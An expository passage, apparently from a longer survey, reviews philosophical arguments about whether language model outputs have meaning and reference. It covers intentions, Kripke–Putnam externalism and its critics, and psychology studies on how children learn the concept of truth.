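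Bender and Koller's second example depends less on what we imagine an octopus could do. They consider a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when run. In this example, a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs. If the code contains only instructions, it's hard to see how the model could learn that "+" means addition rather than subtraction. But real code often includes English comments and tests that give the correct output for a particular input. Ordinary text is similar, because people often write down what happened when they did something. A thought experiment can't show how much a learner can get from such text.

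O's messages might be about something even if O has learned nothing about meaning. Bender and Koller think they aren't, and that A supplies all the sense she finds in them. But imagine a telegraph clerk who knows Morse code and no English, and passes on B's message that there is a bear on the beach. The clerk hasn't learned the meaning of "bear", yet the word he taps out refers to bears. So O's ignorance isn't enough to prove that its words don't refer. The comparison doesn't show that they do, because O, unlike the clerk, composes its own messages.

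### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue directly about the words a model produces:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has intentions of the right kind.
2. Language models don't have intentions of this kind.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's opening examples, Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If they are right, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to take it the other way. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was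 wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either woman. Only the speaker's intentions seem to settle who is wearing whose glasses.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this affects all sentences, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car in Britain. They don't think a speaker's intentions are enough to settle which meaning applies. Sita can't use this sentence in Toronto to tell Canadians about the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

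They give several reasons for thinking that models lack the right intentions, and some are weak. They point out that the token "bat" initially enters a model as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, but attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words. They also note that engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and infer that a model cannot know that its vectors encode language. By that reasoning, a brain could not know that it was seeing anything, since a nerve cell's signals don't show whether they began in an eye or an ear. Their argument that a model's only intentions, if it has any, would be to predict tokens comes close to the redescription fallacy.

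Their comparison with Sita's reasoning is more persuasive. When someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is nearby. She says this because she believes it and wants to help. Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in a model's token-by-token prediction that explains its words the way Sita's belief explains hers.

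Mandelkern and Linzen deny that reference requires intentions, since they think a word's history in a community can fix what it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person isn't talking about the emperor, so, they argue, borrowing a name's reference requires intending to use it as others do. But the example shows only that a contrary intention can break the link with Napoleon, not that every use needs an intention to maintain it. Their stronger argument is that belonging to a community doesn't settle which Muhammad a chatbot refers to when it tells a man of that name his credit score. If a name referred to the main source of the information that accompanied it in training, the chatbot might be talking about a famous boxer.

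They also don't think that conceptual roles can replace intentions, even for "and", which is Piantadosi and Hill's best case. An electronic AND gate has the same pattern of inputs and outputs as the word "and", with 1 and 0 in place of "true" and "false". But we can also read 1 and 0 as high and low voltage, or as bright and dim. The gate's pattern expresses "and" only if its inputs are a pair of claims. So if a model's sentences express no claims, the "and" between them doesn't mean "and" either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the pattern alone is enough, but it doesn't independently show that the sentences express no claims.

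If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." You take "bat" to mean the animal because a claim about sports equipment would be irrelevant and obviously false, and you would learn nothing from it. In their view, the chatbot's "bat" has neither meaning, but the pretence gives you a true belief.

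This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why that interpretation is so often true. Anyone who interpreted ants' tracks with the same charity would learn something about bats only by luck. A chatbot's answers must depend on bats more reliably than that, presumably through the people who wrote about them. The barometer example showed that reliable dependence isn't enough for reference, but the sceptic has to admit that a chatbot is much more like the barometer than like the ants.

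### Human descriptions and the world

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe this dependence with a diagram from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies arrows between objects. The diagram compares two routes from a person with a question to a set of claims about the world:

- On the human route, one arrow goes from the person to texts that people have written, and a second goes from the texts to claims, as the person interprets them.
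- On the model's route, the person's question becomes a string of tokens, the trained model turns these into output tokens, and the person interprets the output as claims.

A separate line of arrows shows training and leads from human texts through tokens and datasets to the model. Another arrow, for experience, goes directly from the person to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and the arrow from its output to claims shows a step taken by the user.

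The model succeeds on a question, *h*, when every claim on its route is also on the human route:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

For example, suppose Alice asks what the main inputs for photosynthesis are. The human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. If the model gives only light and carbon dioxide, its answer is incomplete but passes. If it adds soil, the answer fails, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination. An answer can pass without being true, because the model can repeat a mistake in the texts that people rely on. A true claim also counts as a hallucination if those texts don't support it.

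Floridi and colleagues argue that people ground their words in perception, action, and practices where they give reasons and answer for what they say. In their view, a model does none of this and works only with the resulting texts. They describe it as confined to a "quoted environment", where it can only rearrange quotations and cannot go from the sentence "snow is white" to the whiteness of snow, as people can. They conclude that it circumvents the symbol grounding problem by using words that people have already grounded.

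The diagram illustrates this view but isn't evidence for it, since Floridi and colleagues decided where to draw the arrows. Someone who has never been to France and looks up its capital also goes from a text to a claim without passing through the experience arrow. She differs from the model because her experience of other things has given her the starting vocabulary that Harnad's learner lacks. Floridi and colleagues also concede that one may call a model's outputs "grounded but not by the LLM". If other people's grounding is enough for a word to refer, then "Paris" in the output may refer to Paris even though the model has done nothing to connect them.

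They extend their view to systems that receive photographs or control robots, arguing that these too process representations, such as pixels and sensor readings. Searle similarly thought that adding cameras and microphones to his room would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. But a camera image isn't a human description, as a guidebook is, and human eyes also send signals to the brain. Floridi and colleagues have to explain what experience adds to such signals, and they mostly just assert that people have it and machines don't. The octopus story is about a learner that receives only messages. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that a system that deletes a file and then can't open it gets some feedback from the world on its use of "delete". They add that this feedback mostly arrives as text and changes the model's weights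 only if developers use it for further training.

### Parrots, children and printed signs

A demand for intentions might wrongly exclude a small child who says "dog", since she has no opinions about the conventions of English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the intentions they require are *implicit*. The child needs a concept that goes with the word, and a thought involving that concept has to explain why she says it, but she needn't be able to describe any of this. A parrot that says "dog" only because it has heard the sound fails this test, which seems right.

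This reply lets children count as having intentions, but it also makes it harder to defend the claim that models lack them. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with those things' properties, and an implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. Researchers can look for these states and connections inside a model, and describing how the model learned is not enough to rule them out. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye required more, such as a deliberate plan to communicate, they would risk excluding children again.

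A printed sign has no intentions, but "Wet floor" is about the floor because people designed the sign and put it there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat photocopies similarly. A copy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because its author, Rachel Carson, had the right intentions and the copier preserved her text. They deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. Suppose people spoke English\*, a language with the same syntax and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so what the words mean doesn't affect the model.

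But meaning doesn't affect what a photocopier does either. It would produce the same marks from a page of English\*, and its copy would mean whatever the page meant. The important difference is that a language model writes new sentences, which no author intended. Sceptics still need to explain why words that got their reference from people should lose it when a machine arranges them in a new order.

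## The case that models inherit reference from human speakers

A name can pass through many speakers and still refer to the person who first bore it, and perhaps it can pass through a language model in the same way. Philosophers who defend this idea rely on externalism about reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s to explain how people can talk about things they know almost nothing about.

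### How a name travels

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke attributed to Frege and Russell the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. He objected that people often have no description that fits the right person, or have one that fits someone else. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives an example in Kripke's style. Martha has spent years with an isolated community in the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. She can then ask whether Obama is still alive, or repeat the claim to a friend. In both cases she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

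On Kripke's account, someone first attaches a name to a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and other people then pick up the name from one another. Parents name their baby Richard Feynman and mention him to friends, who mention him to others. Years later, someone who has overheard the name can refer to Feynman, by then a famous physicist, even if they can't remember who mentioned him or tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. Kripke thought that words like "gold" work similarly. People attach the word to the substance that certain items, or nearly all of them, are made of, and later speakers can refer to that substance without knowing what distinguishes it from other substances.

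Kripke says that to inherit a name's reference, someone who hears the name must also intend, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Much of the dispute about language models concerns whether a model must meet it and how it could.

### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

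In his best-known example, Putnam imagines Earth before anyone knew any chemistry, and a distant planet, Twin Earth, that differs from it in only one way. The clear liquid in Twin Earth's rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. People there speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". A woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have the same beliefs about what they call "water" and draw the same inferences from them. But her word refers to H₂O and her counterpart's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids that people on each planet have been talking about.

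If this is right, conceptual role can't determine reference by itself, since the two women's words have the same role. Mandelkern and Linzen answer the possible objection that "water" only came to mean H₂O once chemists had worked out the formula. They say the chemists discovered something about water and did not change what the word meant.

Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech and have no beliefs that would distinguish the two. Yet if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because of the word's history and partly because of *deference*, meaning that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whichever tree the experts use it for.

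### One sentence about Peano

Luke, the student who texted that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, may have known as little about Peano as Martha knew about Obama. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that he had never come across Peano before reading a very short article, which consisted of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His message is false, because it is about Peano. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

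Luke's message would be about Peano even if Luke were wrong to believe that people in Peano's day called him "Peano". Adapting a point of Kripke's, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that the contemporaries of both men called them "Georg Kreisel", and that the two men got their present names only later. Defenders of descriptions can reply that another description still fits Peano, "the person whom other people call 'Peano'". But that description depends on what other people's uses of the name refer to, and Kripke's chain consists of those uses.

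Now suppose that a language model's training text includes the same article, and the model produces the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Mandelkern and Linzen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Luke's word refers to Peano, although Luke has never had any contact with Peano, has no substantial true belief about him and can't tell him from Gödel.
2. So a word can refer without its producer having any of these things.
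3. Luke's word refers to Peano because his use of it goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano.
4. The model's training text also goes back to Peano.
5. So if the model's use of the name continues that history in the right way, its word refers to Peano too.

This is a good reply to the claim that a model's words can't refer because it receives only form. The strings in its training text have histories, and on an externalist view these histories matter even if nobody who uses the strings knows them. Luke, for example, wrongly thinks the history of "Peano" leads back to the person who discovered the proof.

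The argument depends on the condition in step 5, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it holds. Luke belongs to a speech community that uses "Peano" for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants, since chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, but they call this only initial evidence. It is weak evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think fluent conversation is what leads readers to imagine a speaker where there isn't one.

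Mandelkern and Linzen also consider what membership in a speech community might require. It might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", which models should be able to learn because they are links between words. It might also require an intention about what a word refers to. Luke presumably intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but that intention doesn't determine what his word refers to. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the name in line with its history in the community, which even a small child could have. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that models have such intentions, but they warn against asking more of a model than of a child.

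### Which kiwi, and which Muhammad

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best argument against relying on a community was that doing so doesn't settle which of several things an ambiguous word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They cite Coenen and colleagues (2019) on BERT, the older model that fills in missing words. BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses, so one can often tell from the vector which sense is meant. The model's probabilities could also help, since the names of other birds should be more likely when "kiwi" refers to the bird.

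This works for "kiwi", but a chatbot that tells a man called Muhammad his credit score needs a connection to that particular man. Koch's account suggests that a message can provide it, because a chatbot can pick up a name from a message as well as from its training text, though it then has that reference only within the conversation. If Muhammad's bank passes his records to the chatbot, the name in the answer depends on the name in those records, which are about him. A famous boxer isn't the source of this use, even if he is the source of most of what the model has learned about people named Muhammad.

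In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green considers a model whose training text uses "Aristotle" for both the ancient philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. In the model's output, "Aristotle" probably refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the four causes, and to the magnate in a sentence about his wife, Jackie Onassis. In other cases there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. Green doesn't count this against the view that models inherit reference from human speakers, since people's words are also sometimes ambiguous without their noticing.

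### The intention to keep the reference

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, but argues that their words still refer. He argues that Kripke's condition would be too strict if it required speakers to intend to preserve a name's reference every time they used it, because people use familiar names more or less automatically. Once someone has learned a name, Koch thinks it is enough that they don't intend to change its use. But when they first learn it, something has to make their later uses continue those of the speakers they learned it from. In people this is usually an intention, and Koch thinks that in a language model it is the design, because engineers build models to use words "in just the same way" as in the training texts.

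Green objects to both parts of this account. If a woman who had mentioned Obama several times told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him. Her intention could be implicit, like the intentions that guide walking, a possibility Koch doesn't consider. Green also denies that models use words in just the same way as people. A training text may record someone looking at a beach ball and describing it as red, or apologising, but the models Koch discusses can neither see a ball nor apologise.

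Koch doesn't need such a strong claim. His argument requires only that the model's names keep their reference, which they could do even if the model can't apologise to anyone. It is less clear whether the model's design secures this. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, it will go on to use the name for the aardvark. So its design makes it follow whichever use the text in front of it has established, rather than keeping "Napoleon" attached to the emperor. This still helps Koch, because in both cases the name's reference comes from a person who used it.

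Pepp (2025) drops the condition altogether. According to Millière and Buckner, she argues from cases of involuntary reference and from what children can do with language that mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a name's reference. On this view, models can easily produce names that refer. It also seems to imply that when a parrot repeats "dog", the word refers to dogs. That is less strange than it sounds if we distinguish word reference from speaker reference. The parrot need not be referring to anything, just as the telegraph clerk was not when he tapped out "bear".

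Borg (2025) relies on deference. As Millière and Buckner describe the view, a model's words have their usual meanings in the language because the model defers to the linguistic community, though it lacks the kind of mind that could give words their meaning in the first place. It isn't obvious what would count as deferring for a model. Someone who calls an elm a beech will take it back when a botanist corrects her. Chatbots often accept corrections too, but a sceptic will say that they are only producing a likely continuation of the conversation.

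Some externalists don't think Kripke's chain determines what a name refers to. Gareth Evans argued that names sometimes change their reference without anyone intending it, and proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it. Evans meant beliefs and similar states, but Koch suggests that a model's statistics about the words around a name could play the same role. This account fits Luke's case less well, because the only information he associates with "Peano" comes, through somebody's mistake, from what Gödel did. It seems that Luke's own word can refer to Peano only if we count the information of other people who use the name. The same would apply to a model that had read little about Peano, or mostly errors.

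### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that the history of a word can't explain its reference as simply as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest. His argument depends on a theory of explanation: to explain why something happened in one case rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the cases. He uses the example of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. Suppose that John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan do not, and we ask why John got it rather than them. "Because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer if the other two never had syphilis, even though most people with untreated syphilis don't get paresis. It doesn't answer the question if all three had untreated syphilis, because it doesn't cite a difference between them.

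Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to what it does:

1. Why does "water" on Earth refer to H₂O and not to XYZ? Because H₂O has played a part in the history of the word, and XYZ has not.
2. Why does it refer to H₂O and not to oxygen? Oxygen has also played a part in the history of the word, because there is oxygen in every sample of water.
3. So the word's history doesn't give us a difference between H₂O and oxygen.
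4. A theory of what makes "water" refer to H₂O should be able to answer both questions.
5. So the fact that H₂O is in the word's history is not what makes it refer to H₂O.

Going back to when people named water doesn't help, since oxygen was there as well. Ostertag next considers deference to chemists, who might use "water" only when they have pure H₂O in front of them. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water. Limiting the deference to what chemists say in scientific exchanges would require explaining how ordinary speakers defer to just those uses without any relevant beliefs. Chemists' uses also vary within their scientific work. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept water with the usual mixture of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses), while one studying the effects of isotopes may need something more specific.

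An opponent could deny that every "why" question contains a hidden contrast. Ostertag replies that, once someone has mentioned oxygen, tracing the use of "water" back to H₂O doesn't explain much. This seems right, and the problem also affects names. "Peano" doesn't refer to Peano's nose, even though his nose was present whenever anyone introduced him.

Ostertag's argument shows that causal history alone isn't enough, but it applies to human words as much as to a model's. Kripke had at least part of an answer for human words. The people who introduced "gold" meant the substance that certain items had in common, not their colour or shape, and people who introduce Peano mean the man. What these speakers mean may determine which part of the causal history counts. They did this before any language model existed. Someone who learns "water" today doesn't have to rule out oxygen again, and it isn't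 clear why a model should have to, provided that it can join the causal chain at all.

Ostertag accepts that this again depends on Kripke's intention condition. He says a model's words could in principle refer if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage. He doubts that either is true.

### Only people refer

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the whole approach. They agree with Strawson that people refer and words do not. On their view, a word is something like an instruction for building thoughts about the world as the mind represents it. Luke's message and the ants' tracks give readers the same kind of marks. The difference is in the reader, who suspects that somebody meant something by the message, although for all the reader knows a virus on the phone produced it.

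But if we found out that a virus really had produced the message by shuffling letters at random, we would stop thinking that Luke had made a mistake about Peano. So what matters is where the message came from, and readers' suspicions are guesses about that. Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think it obvious that nothing philosophically important would follow even if this model were as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree that the ant-trail model's "Peano" refers to nobody, because the ants that left the trails weren't talking about Peano. This explanation makes it harder to see why the same should be true of a model trained on Wikipedia.

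Baggio and Murphy's point about the scope of externalism is a more serious objection. Names and words like "water" suit a theory of chains that lead back to things, but it is much harder to say what "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when somebody is speaking, and it isn't clear where a chatbot is. Koch extends his argument to words such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball), because people can also introduce these with examples and apply them to anything of the same type. But Green points out that Koch doesn't cover words like "every", "and" or "might". So externalism explains, at best, how some of a model's words could refer.

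Baggio and Murphy deny that a model's words refer, but they still want to be able to check whether what models write is true. If "Peano taught in Bologna" meant nothing until a reader interpreted it, its truth would depend on which reader's interpretation we chose. They therefore suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community. It's hard to see how a character could belong to a community if the system that produces all its words does not, unless belonging depends partly on how other people treat the character.

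### Saying "Mbwa anabweka"

Green thinks that models' words refer, but for a different reason from Koch's. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that a person can perform in speaking. A basic one is the *phatic act* of uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. Green can perform this act by saying the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to "mbwa" being a noun and "anabweka" a verb. The sentence means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" refers to dogs even when Green says it without understanding it. He would perform a further act if he understood the sentence, and another if he committed himself to its truth. None of these acts occurs when dust settles in the shape of the same letters, because grammar has no effect on where the dust falls.

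There is good evidence that models are sensitive to grammar. Green concludes that they perform phatic acts, so the words they produce have their ordinary meanings. This conclusion applies to "every" and "and" as well as to names, and it requires neither intentions to refer nor baptisms.

But sensitivity to nouns and verbs doesn't connect "mbwa" with dogs. A model trained on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\*, in which the words mean different things, would be just as sensitive to grammar. Something must make an ordinary model's output English rather than English\*, and the obvious candidate is that its training text came from English speakers. So Green probably needs something like Koch's appeal to history after all, though perhaps only to connect the model with a whole language, not with each name separately.

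### What the designers wanted

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that models' words get their reference from the people who design the models. It says Koch is wrong to think that a model joins a chain of speakers, because training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without considering what Kant meant.

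The essay compares a chatbot with a bank's computer that sends a message to "SAMUEL". The message may reach a father and son who share that name and an email account, but it is about only one of them, even though nobody at the bank had either in mind. People set up the system so that the name would refer to the right customer. Similarly, a thermostat's temperature display can be true because its makers designed it to be. On this view, engineers designed ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and its words refer when the design works.

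The essay's evidence about training comes partly from asking ChatGPT how it works. This isn't a good way to find out, since ChatGPT replied that it was repeating public descriptions and not observing its own workings. The comparison with counting also doesn't show that reference is lost. If a program counts the names in a book about logic and prints the most frequent one, "Peano", the printed name still seems to refer to Peano. The designers' aims may help explain why a chatbot's sentences count as answers. But the designers need never have heard of Peano, so it must be the text that connects the name with him.

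### A library that makes up names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library contains a great deal of information without believing any of it. They call the view that models are like libraries *bibliotechnism*. On this view, models are a cultural technology, like writing or printing, and their output gets its meaning only from the texts that people wrote.

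They don't think a model has to join a speech community for its words to refer. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, they hold that the words refer because the model is causally sensitive to the *intelligibility* of its training data. This gives them a reply to the argument from English\*. Swapping one set of meanings for another might leave the model unchanged, but if the people who wrote the text hadn't been saying anything, they wouldn't have produced text with the same patterns, and a model trained on their text would write differently.

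Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty for their own view. Models seem able to introduce new names, including names for things they have just made. They give the example of a model naming parts of a picture it has drawn in ASCII art, which is made of keyboard characters. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draw a castle and name its towers. The chatbot draws one, calls the left-hand tower "Velmar" and the right-hand tower "Ostrin", and adds that Ostrin is taller. The user can check this against the drawing, so "Ostrin" seems to refer to the right-hand tower. But the name can't have got this reference from the training text, because the tower didn't exist when people wrote that text.

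Kripke allows people to introduce a name with a description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do this too. If the model's words "tower" and "right-hand" have inherited their reference, then "the right-hand tower" picks out the tower, and the model could use that phrase to introduce "Ostrin" as the tower's name. But a sentence can look like a naming without naming anything. If the ants had traced "Let's call this beach Ostrin" in the sand, the beach would not have acquired a name.

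Lederman and Mahowald's solution is to allow that models may have intentions. They adopt *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the most tractable way to explain what it does. If the user asks for a flag on Ostrin and the chatbot redraws the castle with a flag on the right-hand tower, a natural explanation is that the chatbot intended "Ostrin" to refer to that tower. But giving models intentions weakens the comparison with libraries, which have none. And if models have the intentions needed to introduce names, they may also have the ones that Kripke required for borrowing them. Bibliotechnism would then no longer be needed to explain why old names refer. Critics of interpretationism will also object that an explanation can be convenient without being true.

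Pepp suggests that introducing a name requires something more primitive than beliefs and intentions, which she calls *basic reference*. This is an ability to have a particular object in mind that doesn't depend on language. A model might achieve it by processing its input and what it has already written. The proposal fits the castle unusually well, because the castle is made of characters and the model can process all of them. It would be harder to apply to a text-only model that made up a name for a crater on the moon. Interpretationism applies equally to the castle and the crater, as long as attributing intentions explains the model's behaviour. Pepp's proposal requires less of a model than Lederman and Mahowald's, but she has to explain what it would mean for a network to have one particular tower in mind.

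The user might also complete the naming. She asked for names, and when she writes "Put a flag on Ostrin", she uses the name with an ordinary human intention. This would explain how "Ostrin" comes to refer once she has accepted it, but not how a name could refer if a model made it up and nobody ever read it.

### Reference without understanding

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a story about Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text messages and responds to his brainwaves. Somehow he learns to use it, and eventually sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that he has joined our speech community and referred to Peano. If so, someone can refer to things without ever having seen or touched anything beyond a screen.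 But Izzy is a person who wants to get out and presumably means what he writes, so the story doesn't show that a system without a mind could refer as he does.

If the argument from inheritance works, a chatbot that repeats Luke's claim has produced a false sentence about Peano. A chatbot's biography of Peano can contain errors, and we can say so without pretending that a person wrote it. The argument would not show that the chatbot itself refers to Peano. Koch leaves that question open, though he is sympathetic to the idea that a model refers to whatever its words refer to.

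The argument also wouldn't show that the chatbot understands what it has written. Green can say something true in Swahili without knowing what he is saying, and Koch thinks that Bender and Koller's octopus could fail to recognise a coconut even if its word "coconut" referred to coconuts. A chatbot can usually say far more about Peano than Luke can, which may be a reason to think it has some understanding of who Peano was. But inheritance doesn't depend on how much a model can say, so the argument would apply just as well to a much cruder model that had picked up the name from one false sentence and could only repeat it.

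## How people learn and use the word "true"

A child who is learning to talk hears people say things, agree, disagree and put one another right, and before long she joins in. Nobody shows her a sentence and a fact and teaches her to tell whether the two agree. One objection to the correspondence theory, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, starts from this observation:

1. Children learn the word "true" by learning to assent to what people say, dissent from it and correct it.
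2. Nobody teaches them to compare sentences with facts.
3. A word's meaning consists in the use that people learn to make of it.
4. So "true" does not mean "agrees with the facts", and correspondence is something that philosophers have added.

The first two steps are claims about how children learn, which psychologists can test. The third is a philosophical claim that no study of children could establish. Someone could accept all of the objection's claims about children and still think that truth is correspondence. Horwich rejects correspondence without relying on any view about childhood.

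Step 2 also depends on what counts as comparing. If it means looking at an animal and deciding whether "That's a dog" is right, parents teach it whenever they correct a child's word. Nobody can compare a sentence with the world as it is before anyone has thought about it, but correspondence theorists don't need anyone to do that. Psychologists can find out whether children accept and reject statements in response to how things are or to something else, such as how much they like the speaker.

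### Accepting comes before labelling

*Right and Righteous* (Lyon, Quas and Carrick, 2013) tested 104 children aged two to five. Even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones, but children only later learned to label statements as the truth or a lie. *Young children's competency to take the oath* (Lyon, Carrick and Quas, 2010) found the same order in children aged four to six. The youngest made almost no mistakes in accepting true statements and rejecting false ones, but labelling still improved with age.

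When children start using the labels "truth" and "lie", they don't use them quite as adults do. Wandrey, Quas and Lyon (2012), in *Does valence matter?*, showed 51 children aged four to six stories in which characters admitted or denied doing something good or bad. The children were better at identifying the truth-tellers and liars when the deed was good. Wandrey and her colleagues think that young children at first stretch "lie" to cover bad acts in general, and "truth" to cover good ones. But stories about wrongdoing may make children look more confused than they are. In a second study by Lyon and colleagues, 128 children aged three to five were good at connecting true and false statements with "truth", "lie", "mistake", "right" and "wrong". They judged statements by whether they fitted the facts, and showed little awareness that the difference between a lie and a mistake depends on what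 the speaker knew.

These findings support step 1 of the objection, since children can already assent and dissent before they learn the word "truth". They give less support to step 2. Suppose a two-year-old accepts "That's a dog" when someone says it of a dog and rejects it when someone says it of a cat. She hears the same words both times, so her response must depend on the animal. She may only be disagreeing with the speaker, without yet having an opinion about a sentence, but she still disagrees because the animal is a cat.

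### A coin in one of two boxes

Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, mention a 21-month-old who pointed to her cup of milk, said "Beer!", laughed, and added "Beer no!" She seems to have found it funny that the word didn't fit. To find out what children understand about falsity, Mascaro and Morin ran six studies with 140 French children aged two to five. An experimenter pretended to hide a coin in one of two boxes, and the child had to say where it was.

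The first study had 13 two-year-olds. When the experimenter said that a coin was not in one of two boxes, 11 of them chose the other box. In a second task, a puppet patted one of the boxes and said that the coin was in it, and the experimenter added that this wasn't true, but 10 of the 13 chose that box anyway. Mascaro and Morin suggest that the children may not have understood the word "true" yet.

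Three-year-olds did better. Of 17 who heard that the puppet's claim was true, 16 chose the box it had named, and of 32 who heard that the claim wasn't true, 23 chose the other box. The children used what the puppet had said to work out where the coin must be. If they had taken "not true" to mean only that the puppet was no help, they would have ignored it and picked a box at random.

In these tasks the experimenter repeated the puppet's claim when denying it, so the children could have answered without thinking of the claim as something the puppet had said. In the third study, with 18 three-year-olds, the experimenter said only that the puppet was mistaken. The children chose correctly 86% of the time when the puppet had said where the coin was, and 75% of the time when the experimenter had only reported what the puppet believed. The same children were correct only 22% of the time on standard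 false-belief tests, such as predicting where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away.

In the fourth study, which was harder, a frog believes that the coin is in the red box and an elephant thinks the frog is mistaken, but the elephant is mistaken. So the coin is in the red box. The 26 four-year-olds got this right 73% of the time and the 12 five-year-olds 96% of the time. Two further studies gave similar results with puppets that didn't reach for a box, which rules out the possibility that the children took "mistaken" to mean just "reached for the wrong box".

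Mascaro and Morin conclude that three-year-olds can assess a mismatch between a representation and what it is meant to represent, which sounds like an early form of the correspondence theory. In these tasks, the children reasoned from a verdict on the puppet's words to a conclusion about the coin. They didn't compare anyone's words with the coin's position, because the boxes stayed shut and the coin was in a bag under the table. They knew what follows from "That's not true", but the same things follow from it on every serious theory of truth, so the results don't favor the correspondence theory.

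### Whom to believe

Young children often fail to use this knowledge. In earlier experiments that Mascaro and Morin describe, three-year-olds kept trusting someone who misled them on as many as ten trials in a row. They seem to find spoken claims especially hard to resist. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal and colleagues had an experimenter mislead three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them it was somewhere it wasn't or by marking the wrong place with an arrow. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard the claim kept being fooled. Mascaro and Morin think that children like these understand falsity well enough and are simply trusting. In the coin studies, the experimenter contradicted the puppet, so the children had someone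 else to trust.

Children are more selective about whom they believe when they can choose between informants. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who named things correctly and another who named them wrongly. Both then gave names for unfamiliar objects. The children who had consistently identified the reliable person preferred the names that person gave. Pasquini (2007) points out that children need some way of choosing, because they have to take other people's word for the shape of the Earth and the existence of germs.

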